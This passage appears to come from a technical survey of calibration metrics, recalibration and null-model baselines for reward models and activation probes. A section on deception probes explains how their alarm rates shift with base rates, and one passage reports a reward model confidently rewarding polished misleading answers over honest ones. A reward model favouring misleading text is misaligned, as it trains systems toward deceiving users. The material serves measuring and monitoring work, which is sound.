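Calibration checks test claim 2, that a model's probabilities match frequencies. Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, they pool different pairs with similar predicted probabilities, so they don't need repeated labels for the same pair.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To make a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts held-out cases into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width, and plots the share of positive labels in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which studies how well language models' confidence matches their accuracy, replaces the bins with a smooth curve. The estimate at each point on the curve gives the most weight to cases with similar predictions.

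Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a reward model's predictions average 60% in a bin of 200 pairs, 75% in a bin of 500 and 95% in a bin of 300, while labelers agree with it 58%, 70% and 83% of the time. The gaps are 2, 5 and 12 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by bin size, is 6.5 points. The model is overconfident in all three bins, and the gap is largest in the bin where its confidence is highest.

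Preference datasets usually store the preferred response first. If the analyst keeps that order, the first response wins every time, so a prediction of 70% is compared with an observed frequency of 100%. One solution is to take the higher-scoring response in each pair and count how often labelers picked it. *RewardUQ* instead includes each pair in both orders, with the label reversed in the second. This makes the diagram symmetric about its center, and an overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal. The second copy of each pair adds no information, so 500 pairs still count as 500 observations, not 1,000, in the error bar calculation.

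### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. If all cases in a bin have the same prediction $\hat\pi_b$, the score splits exactly into

$$\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\hat\pi_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\bar y(1-\bar y),$$

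where $\bar y_b$ is the share of positive labels in the bin and $\bar y$ is the overall share. Discrimination measures how far the model separates cases with different frequencies. The last term depends only on the labels.

For example, two probes might score the same 1,000 statements, half of which are true. The first gives every statement 50%. Its calibration error and discrimination are both zero, and its Brier score is 0.25. The second gives 95% to 500 statements, of which 80% are true, and 5% to the other 500, of which 20% are true. Its calibration error is $0.15^2=0.0225$ and its discrimination is $0.3^2=0.09$, so its Brier score is 0.1825. The second probe is more useful, even though its ECE is 15 points and the first probe's is zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which deals with reward models that score the steps of a solution, also warns that binned measures fall to zero for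 a model that always returns the dataset's average.

### Errors that a perfect model shows

ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated, all its probabilities are near 0.7, and an analyst checks it on 500 pairs in ten bins of 50. The observed frequency in a bin has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}}=0.065.$$

The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average absolute gap is 5.2 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages absolute gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel, and the ECE is about 5 points even though the true error is zero.

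With 5,000 pairs in ten bins, sampling noise alone would produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.6 points. Using more bins increases the noise. With 500 pairs in 100 bins of five, it would produce an ECE of about 17 points. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. If labelers agree with the model 62% of the time where it predicts 68%, and 68% of the time where it predicts 62%, a bin with equal numbers of both kinds of pairs shows no gap. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases and bins.

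Simulation shows how large the ECE would be by chance if the model were calibrated. The analyst keeps the model's predictions, uses each predicted probability to draw an artificial label, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. In the example with bins of 50, about 95% of the simulated values would fall below 7.3 points, so an observed ECE of 6 would be no evidence of miscalibration, while an ECE of 9 would be strong evidence.

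### Formal tests

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) removes the bias by dropping the terms that cause it. Let $r_i$ be the residual for case $i$. Squaring a bin's total residual produces terms $r_i^2$, which are positive even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and products $r_ir_j$ of different cases, which average zero in that case. T-Cal keeps only the products. If the model is overconfident in a bin, the residuals there tend to have the same sign, so their products are positive on average.

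Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration Tests in Multi-class Classification*, do without bins. For a model with two outcomes, one version of their statistic amounts to

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}k(\hat\pi_i,\hat\pi_j)\,r_ir_j.$$

The kernel $k$ is a weight that falls as two predictions get further apart. With $k=e^{-|\hat\pi_i-\hat\pi_j|/0.1}$, for instance, a pair of cases with predictions of 70% and 72% gets a weight of 0.82, and a pair with predictions of 70% and 90% gets 0.14. One can use simulated labels to find the cut-off for either statistic.

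Lee and colleagues prove that no test can detect miscalibration reliably unless the true frequency changes smoothly with the predicted probability. If a model's predictions were 10 points too high at 70.1%, 10 points too low at 70.2%, and so on, the errors of neighboring cases would cancel in any feasible sample. They also show that their test, T-Cal, detects errors about as small as any test can when the frequency does change smoothly.

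### Recalibration

A developer can often correct a miscalibrated model's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every score difference by one number $T$, chosen to minimize the log loss on held-out comparisons. Suppose the model gives the higher-scoring response a 95% chance of being preferred when two scores differ by three points, but labelers prefer that response only 80% of the time. Setting $T=2.16$ corrects this, but it also lowers the prediction for a one-point difference from 73% to 61%. If labelers prefer the higher-scoring response at a different rate for one-point differences, no single value of $T$ can correct both predictions.

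Platt scaling adds an intercept to temperature scaling, so the corrected probability is $\sigma(as+b)$ for a score $s$. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases. If the observed frequencies in three equal groups, in order of predicted probability, are 62%, 58% and 81%, it assigns 60% to each of the first two. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression and binning can correct more kinds of error than temperature scaling, but they fit more noise in small samples. With any of these methods, measuring the corrected model's calibration requires cases that the developer did not use to fit the correction.

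Temperature scaling never changes which response scores higher, so accuracy and best-of-$N$ selection stay the same. It does affect RLHF, where halving every score is equivalent to doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### A reward model that depends only on length

Suppose every prompt in a dataset has one response of about 100 words and one of about 300, and labelers pick the longer one 65% of the time. A reward model that scores every long response 0.62 and every short response 0 predicts a 65% chance that labelers will pick the longer response in every pair. It is perfectly calibrated on new pairs from the same source, so a calibration test will reject it no more often than expected by chance. But its scores contain no information about quality beyond what response length provides.

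A reward model that uses only length can be perfectly calibrated even when the labels contain much more information. If the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and labelers pick it 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, they pick it 65% of the time overall. A length-only model that predicts 65% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, and so is a second model that predicts 90% when the longer response is better and 40% when it is worse. The second model gives the better response the higher score in every pair, while the length-only model does so in half of them. The Brier score also measures discrimination, so it is lower (better) for the second model, at 0.165, than for the length-only model, at 0.2275.

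A model that groups pairs by any feature, however irrelevant, and predicts each group's preference rate is calibrated by design.

A calibrated reward model's output can be near 50% because people disagree about which response is better, or because the model lacks the information to predict which one they prefer. The difference matters when researchers treat the outputs as the rates at which people prefer each response. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how many labels a company must inspect to detect a careless annotator. For datasets without preference probabilities, they calibrated an open-source reward model and used its outputs as estimates. In three of their four datasets, most probabilities were close enough to 50% that an inspector would need 100 to 500 labels. They attribute this to the vagueness of people's preferences, but where the probabilities came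 from the reward model, values near 50% may also reflect the model's lack of information.

### Calibration within subgroups

On pairs where the longer response is better, labelers pick it 90% of the time, but the length-only model predicts 65%. Checking calibration separately on these pairs would expose the error. However, someone must first have judged which response is better. Topic, language and response length are easier to record than quality.

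*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) studies probes that predict, before a language model starts to write, whether it will answer a question correctly. Probes trained on English kept a useful AUROC in other languages, but their ECE and Brier scores got worse because the same predicted probability corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Averaging over languages can hide some of this error, since predictions that are too high in one language can partly cancel those that are too low in another. Training on several languages together brought the calibration curves closer to the diagonal, but some error remained.

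*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) requires calibration within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. Its algorithm looks for a group in which the cases given a particular prediction have outcomes at a different frequency from the one predicted, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no such group. An analyst who grouped responses by topic, language and length would catch the length-only model whenever one of these was related to quality.

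Subgroup checks soon run short of data. With 500 pairs, 20 non-overlapping groups and ten bins, each combination of group and bin has 2.5 pairs on average. More data would solve this, but it wouldn't help if the labels don't depend on quality. If labelers pick the longer response 65% of the time regardless of content, the length-only model predicts the exact preference rate for every pair, so it is calibrated in every subgroup that anyone could define from the prompts and responses. Claims 2 and 3 then hold, but claim 4 fails completely.

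### Anthropic's early plots

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked calibration because they planned to use the scores as a training signal. They held out 35% of their roughly 140,000 comparisons for this check, instead of their usual 5%. With about 49,000 test pairs split into ten equal-sized bins, each with accuracy near 70%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an expected calibration error (ECE) of only about half a percentage point by chance.

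The researchers plotted how often labelers picked the higher-scoring response at each score difference, alongside the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A reward model trained and tested on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident, meaning that labelers agreed with it somewhat more often than it predicted. The labelers had also rated the strength of each preference, and the researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest rating, so the plots leave out near-ties.

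Bai and colleagues concluded that a rise in reward should predict how often people will prefer the trained policy to a reference model, as long as the scores stay within the range of the plots. They write that calibration gets worse at higher scores. One of their plots shows accuracy falling when both responses score above a threshold, but this could happen even with a perfectly calibrated model because, as they note, high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. A difference of 0.2 points corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

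Anthropic's researchers asked separately whether the models had learned to favor helpful and harmless responses. On about 320 test comparisons, the researchers agreed with the labelers only about 63% of the time, so a probability that is accurate for the labelers' choices can be quite inaccurate for the researchers'. On another set of comparisons, designed to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was 86% accurate but confidently wrong in three cases. Each time, it scored a polished, misleading response above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading response was an explanation of US presidential elections with subtle errors. Researchers had written it themselves, and it was probably unlike the model-written responses used in training.

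### Calibration under shifted prompts and responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an OpenAssistant reward model on comparisons of summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and calculated ECE with ten bins.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
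|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| translated | translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

The model was poorly calibrated even on the original English text. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 87%. Translating the responses would have lowered average confidence by about one point, while accuracy fell by nearly seven. Translating the prompts would have lowered it by almost six points, while accuracy fell by two, so the lower ECE would not mean the model was judging summaries better.

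In another experiment, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. As they altered more words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and calibration got worse. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became excellent, better than on intact text. A reward model that gives 50% to two strings of random words is calibrated for the same reason as a probe that always gives the base rate. The researchers caution that the original labels may not apply to badly damaged text.

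### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent ECE figures range from under 3 points to 27, partly because the studies use different labels and definitions. *RewardUQ* reports ECEs below 10 points on RewardBench for its four methods, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers had chosen settings that kept ECE to at most 5 points on about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

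*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses RewardBench, and reports an ECE of 26.7 points and 69.6% accuracy for a baseline language model with 32 billion parameters. A reward model of the same size, trained to predict a distribution over ratings, had an ECE of 10.6 points and 81.0% accuracy, and a version with further training had an ECE of 5.2 points and 90.9% accuracy. The researchers first merged the ratings into three tiers (bad, normal and good), so these figures describe a coarser prediction than a Bradley–Terry probability.

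*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's ordinary conversations with AI systems, reports the lowest figure. After Platt scaling was fitted to half of a benchmark, RM-Bench Normal, the ECE on the other half was below 3 points. This is a favorable test because the correction was fitted and tested on the same kind of comparison.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) examined Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the one correct response out of four. Models with lower expected calibration error tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strongest for safety and for recognizing off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

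Their measure pools the probabilities of all four responses, so here too a reward model that scored every response equally would have an ECE of zero. The printed formula divides a response's score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley–Terry scores are logarithms of strengths, so the formula needs $e^r$ in place of $r$. If the researchers used raw scores, which can be negative, their figures don't measure the calibration of the models' Bradley–Terry probabilities.

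Benchmark labels can also make a good model of human preferences look miscalibrated. If 75% of people prefer the correct answer in every pair, a reward model that predicts 75% is calibrated to human preferences but 25 points underconfident on a benchmark that always counts the correct answer as the winner.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) collected ten labels for each of 1,000 test comparisons, so it can check more than the average within each bin. Its judges are language models that state a probability, and the labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing various personas. For a judge based on Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 12.9 to 8.3 points and left agreement with the majority label at 80.7%. Training the judge with a reward based on the Brier score left ECE slightly higher, at 8.8 points, but raised agreement to 87.1% and reduced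 the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.095. Choosing between the two by ECE alone would therefore have selected the temperature-scaled judge, which agreed with the majority label less often.

Even the better judge was often far off on individual comparisons. The mean squared gap between its probability and the share of the ten labels was 0.076. If the labels are independent, sampling noise in the share explains at most 0.025 of this. The root-mean-square gap between the judge's probability and the true rate was therefore at least 22 points, far more than its ECE of 8.8 points.

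### Other uses of the word

Some papers use "calibration" to mean other properties. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if each response's score matches its rank among responses to the same prompt, so that a response ranked above 80% of the others scores 0.8. The paper checked this with 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The check uses no human labels, and any reward model, including the length-only one with ties broken at random, can pass it if the developer replaces each score with its rank.

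*CHARM* (2025) adjusts a reward model so that the win rates it implies between language models match those expected from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous responses. This can correct a bias toward one language model's outputs. The probabilities for individual pairs of responses may still be wrong, because errors on different prompts can cancel in a win rate.

### Probes

Two predictors with nearly the same AUROC can differ widely in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with a forecasting model's stated confidence as predictors of whether the model's forecast will turn out correct. Their AUROCs on 3,020 forecasts were 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had an ECE of 4.4 points and the stated confidence had an ECE of 9.3. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those with 75% came true 44% of the time. With ten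 equal bins, chance alone would account for about 2 points of either ECE.

Other probes rank well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for the correctness of medical statements had an average ECE of 34.1 points across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. Platt scaling reduced the average to 13.5 points, but 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 5 points. Isotonic regression reduced the average only to 23.4 points, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

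For one language model, the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A developer who set an alarm threshold using one style could therefore miss most errors in another, even if the AUROC was good for both.

At the other extreme, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs between 0 and 1 point on scientific papers, Reddit posts, Yelp reviews and news, in what the researchers describe as a small-scale analysis. As the example with 500 pairs shows, a small test of moderate probabilities would produce a larger ECE by chance, so almost all of the probes' predictions were probably close to 0 or 1 and correct. That is good performance on these texts, but it doesn't test whether a prediction of 70% would be accurate.

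### When the share of positives changes

Developers often train deception probes on equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, although deception may be rare in use. A probe that is calibrated on the balanced data will then give probabilities that are much too high. Bayes' rule shows how to correct them. If $q$ is the share of positive cases,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid h)}{P(\text{no}\mid h)}=\log\frac{p(h\mid\text{yes})}{p(h\mid\text{no})}+\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

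Only the last term, the prior log-odds, depends on $q$. The developer therefore adds the difference in prior log-odds to the probe's output:

$$\log\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{new}}}-\log\frac{q_{\text{old}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}}.$$

When the share of deceptive responses falls from 50% to 1%, the correction adds −4.6 to the probe's log-odds, which turns a prediction of 95% into 16%. At low base rates, even a confident alarm is therefore usually false. The correction changes only the probe's intercept, so its ranking of responses and its AUROC stay the same. Pairwise reward models don't need this correction because, when the responses are in random order, the first one is preferred half the time in any dataset.

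This works only if the original probabilities are calibrated. If an original probability of 95% should have been 80%, the corrected probability should be 4% rather than 16%. The developer also needs to know the new share. If it is unknown, the developer can estimate it by trying values until the average corrected probability on unlabelled new cases equals the assumed share.

All of this assumes that the distribution of activations within each class is the same in use as in training, and that only the proportion of deceptive to honest responses changes. A new language or a new kind of deception breaks this assumption, and changing the intercept doesn't correct for that.

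In Basu and colleagues' medical data, for example, hazards made up 36% of the 400 cases but only 6% of the real patient messages. If a probe were calibrated on all 400 cases, correcting for the hazard rate in real messages would lower a 50% prediction to about 10%. But physicians wrote most of the hazards, and these may produce different activations from hazards described in patients' own words. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 10%, and the real messages contain too few hazards to estimate it reliably.

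## Comparing probes with random labels and random networks

Suppose a probe classifies film reviews as positive or negative from a network's activations. Half the reviews are positive, so guessing would get 50% right, and the probe gets 75%. But none of the extra 25 points may come from the network's training. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector. If "terrible" occurs mostly in negative reviews, its vector shifts the activations in roughly the same direction each time, and the probe can learn to associate that direction with negative reviews.

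Chance performance is the right baseline for the claim that the activations carry some information about sentiment. It is far too low for the second half of claim 4, that the network itself computes and uses the information the probe detects. A null model, which is a version of the data or network without the effect under study, gives a more demanding baseline. Researchers use several null models, and each addresses a different explanation of a high score.

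| Null model | What it preserves | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| shuffled labels | the activations and the share of each label | luck |
| an arbitrary label for each word | the activations and one consistent rule per word | the probe can memorize any word list |
| a reinitialized network | the architecture and the input text | the words themselves, randomly mixed, are enough |
| random upper layers over trained embeddings | the vectors that the network learned for single words | those vectors, randomly mixed, are enough |

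A probe trained on shuffled labels scores about as well as guessing on held-out data, however many parameters it has. Comparing a single probe with this baseline therefore rarely changes the conclusion about the probe when there is plenty of test data. The comparison is most useful after a search, such as a search for the best layer. If several examples come from one prompt and share a label, the researcher has to shuffle labels between prompts, so that examples from the same prompt still share a label. Otherwise the shuffled data contain more independent labels than the real data, and the baseline scores vary too little.

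### Arbitrary labels for words

A probe for parts of speech can get most words right by memorizing a list in which "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this capacity with a control task. Each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random part of speech, drawn with the same frequencies as in the real data, and keeps that tag everywhere it occurs, so "dog" might always be a verb. Unlike shuffled labels, these assignments carry over from training sentences to test sentences, so a probe that memorizes words can score far above chance. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

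They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with a corpus that uses 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly, since the same probe learns an arbitrary list of labels almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to keep such probes simple, didn't help, and with two hidden layers it reduced selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

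Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently than accuracy did. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, rather than because that layer represents grammar better. They also passed ELMo's word embeddings, its vectors for single words, through an untrained network as another baseline. The linear probe was 96.3% accurate on that network's output, 0.3 points less than on ELMo's second layer.

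Accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" can't be quite right to describe these tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. In that paper, the same linear probe scored 75.7% on the arbitrary tags with the untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. A difference in selectivity between layers can therefore come from either the linguistic task or the control task.

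*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task removes ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it is always one or the other, so the best possible model is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe had the lowest selectivity of those tested, but a comparison with random networks suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they measure a probe's capacity to memorize words better than they measure what the network learned.

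### Charging for the probe's complexity

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. A correct prediction made with 95% confidence takes 0.07 bits, and a wrong one takes 4.3. The recipient also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to describe it.

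Their online code includes this cost without sending any weights. With $K$ possible labels, each of the first $t_1$ labels costs $\log_2K$ bits. Sender and recipient then train identical probes on those examples, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

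Here $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the training set then roughly doubled at each step. A probe that learns from few examples soon needs fewer bits per label, while one that has to memorize thousands of separate facts needs nearly the full number for a long time.

Their other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the weights. To the bits needed for the labels, it adds a measure of how far the distribution of the weights after training is from a prior distribution. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions add few bits. The two codes gave similar results.

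On ELMo's first layer, the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the arbitrary tags. Without a probe, either set would take more than 5,000 kilobits. The method is most useful for the word embeddings, where accuracy is misleading. A large probe got 93.7% of real tags right and 96.3% of arbitrary ones, because an arbitrary tag depends only on the word, while a real one sometimes depends on the sentence. But the real tags took only 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the arbitrary ones. Accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight of ten settings of the probe's size and depth, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

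Code length still depends on the form of the probe and how it learns, as well as on the network. The online code also depends on the order of the examples. No set number of bits separates "encoded" from "not encoded", so researchers need a comparison here too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes as the standard methods for neural networks.

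### Random layers over trained embeddings

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy in which they replaced all weights above the embeddings with random matrices. This null keeps everything ELMo learned about single words. The table gives accuracy and, in parentheses, the length of the online code in kilobits.

| Task | Embeddings alone | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
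| part of speech | 91.3% (462) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
| type of phrase | 75.9% (1,149) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
| semantic role | 81.1% (381) | 84.4% (365) | 91.9% (212) |
| coreference | 89.9% (60) | 90.7% (65) | 92.9% (51) |

For parts of speech, the random layer saves 62% as many bits relative to the embeddings as the trained layer does. Random weights mix information from neighboring words into each word's activations, which helps a lot on this task because a word that follows "the" is unlikely to be a verb. For phrase types, the random layer saves only 12% as many bits as the trained layer. On coreference, where the probe predicts whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the random layer increases accuracy by 0.8 points but lengthens the code, because the extra training data the probe needs adds more bits than the higher accuracy saves.

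### A p-value from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks have a similar problem, and proposes testing them on networks known to contain nothing relevant.

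The researcher applies the full method to the trained network and to $B$ networks with random weights. If $T$ is the score, such as a probe's held-out accuracy, the Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04, because both counts include the trained network. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, each rank would be equally likely, so a 5% test would reject at most 5% of the time for any number of random networks $B$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

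The paper reports three experiments, each with $B=100$ and ten-fold cross-validation.

The researchers first trained linear probes on 1,000 film reviews to read sentiment from each layer of BERT, a language model. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the trained network's score was not distinguishable from those of reinitialized networks at any layer. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers. Each probe had 900 training examples for BERT's 768 activations per layer, few enough that a linear probe can fit even random labels perfectly. Probes trained on so little data are noisy on any network, so the experiment may have missed a real difference.

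In the part-of-speech task with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of this information can already be read from the embeddings and is still readable after passing through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained network adds.

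The third experiment revisits the finding that probes can read the coordinates of places from a language model's activations, using Pythia-160m. The null kept the model's trained embeddings and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so the probe could explain nearly half the variance in latitude and longitude before the network had processed the names. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. This is strong evidence that training the upper layers matters, but most of what the probe reads was available without those layers.

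Testing every layer requires a correction for multiple comparisons, and 100 random networks are too few for the simplest one, the Bonferroni correction. With 12 layers, a layer is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer random networks, because it gives one p-value for the whole search.

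The paper also lists random rotations of the activations among the null models that take little compute. These can't test a ridge probe on unscaled activations. Rotating the weights along with the activations changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the probe's score stays exactly the same and the p-value is always 1. Rotation is a sensible null for claims about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

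### False positives from cross-validation

A researcher who can't afford hundreds of refits may use a formula for the null distribution instead. For a fixed probe and a fresh sample with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases, the AUROC under the null averages 0.5, and its standard deviation is exactly

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}.$$

With 150 cases of each kind, the standard deviation of the AUC under the null hypothesis is 0.033, and a one-sided 5% test rejects above 0.555. But probes trained on small datasets are usually evaluated by cross-validation, which uses every case for both training and testing. The scores in one fold then depend on labels from the other folds, so the formula for the standard deviation no longer applies exactly.

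Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that detect demographic information, such as gender or religion, in language models. They replaced the activations with noise and ran their full procedure up to 1,000 times in each of 12 settings. The procedure averaged five-fold cross-validation results over five random splits.

In 11 settings the standard deviation of the AUROC was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value, and a nominal 5% test gave false positives 6.7% to 11% of the time. An earlier version of the analysis treated the five splits as independent and divided $\sigma_0$ by $\sqrt5$, which lowers the cut-off in the example to 0.525. That test gave false positives 22% to 32% of the time. Splitting the same 300 cases again doesn't produce new cases, so an accidental correlation between noise and labels persists through every split.

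Hai and Li therefore use $1.4\sigma_0$, which raises the cut-off to 0.577. False positives fell to between 1.7% and 4.1%. The twelfth setting drew more examples than the pool of sentences contained, so some were duplicates. The standard deviation there was 1.92 times the formula's value, and even the corrected test gave false positives 12% of the time. The multiplier of 1.4 comes from this one procedure, so a researcher using different folds, probes or sample sizes should measure it again on noise.

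Running more tests also makes a false positive more likely. With 24 combinations of model and demographic attribute, the uncorrected test produced at least one false positive in 83% to 95% of simulated studies. With the multiplier and a Bonferroni correction, the figure was at most 3% in the settings with 1,000 runs. On real activations, the multiplier removed 14 of 176 detections, all 14 in cases where few texts carried demographic information.

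The same paper shows that a probe can easily fail to beat the null. When every text contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC rounded to 1.000 for all six language models and all four attributes. When 30% of 300 texts had a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73. Hai and Li calculate that when about 5% or 6% of 300 texts have markers, even an ideal probe detects the information only about half the time. Below that share, they write, an auditor who finds nothing should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. The scores of 1.000 are also less impressive than they look, since a probe could probably tell "man" from "woman" easily in a random network too.

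### Information beyond the model's outputs

A claim that a probe detects information the model's outputs don't reveal can also rest on beating the wrong baseline. Some image classifiers decide for each image which parts of the network to use, or how much weight to give each layer. Adding these routing signals to a probe often improves its predictions of whether the classifier is right, and researchers have taken this to mean that routing contains information about errors that the outputs don't.

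The inference can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose an output $O$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the classifier is right 73% of the time when $O$ is −1 or 1 and 50% of the time when it is 0. The best a logistic probe on $O$ can do is predict 65% for every image, because its curve can't rise on both sides of zero. Adding $R=O^2$ lets the probe predict all three rates exactly and lowers its average log loss by 0.026, even though $R$ contains no information that isn't already in $O$.

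In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how often such false gains appear in practice. For each of six trained classifiers, they split 10,000 images in half. On one half, they fitted a logistic curve for the probability that the classifier is right, given its confidence. On the other half, they kept the real outputs and routing signals but drew new right-or-wrong labels from that curve. The routing signals still correlated with confidence, but by construction they added no information about the new labels beyond what confidence already provided.

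They drew 100 sets of labels per classifier and counted a gain when the 95% intervals for improvement in log loss and Brier score were both above zero. A linear probe showed no gain in any of the 600 comparisons based on confidence alone. A small neural network showed a gain in 308 of them (51%), even though both versions of the probe had the same number of inputs.

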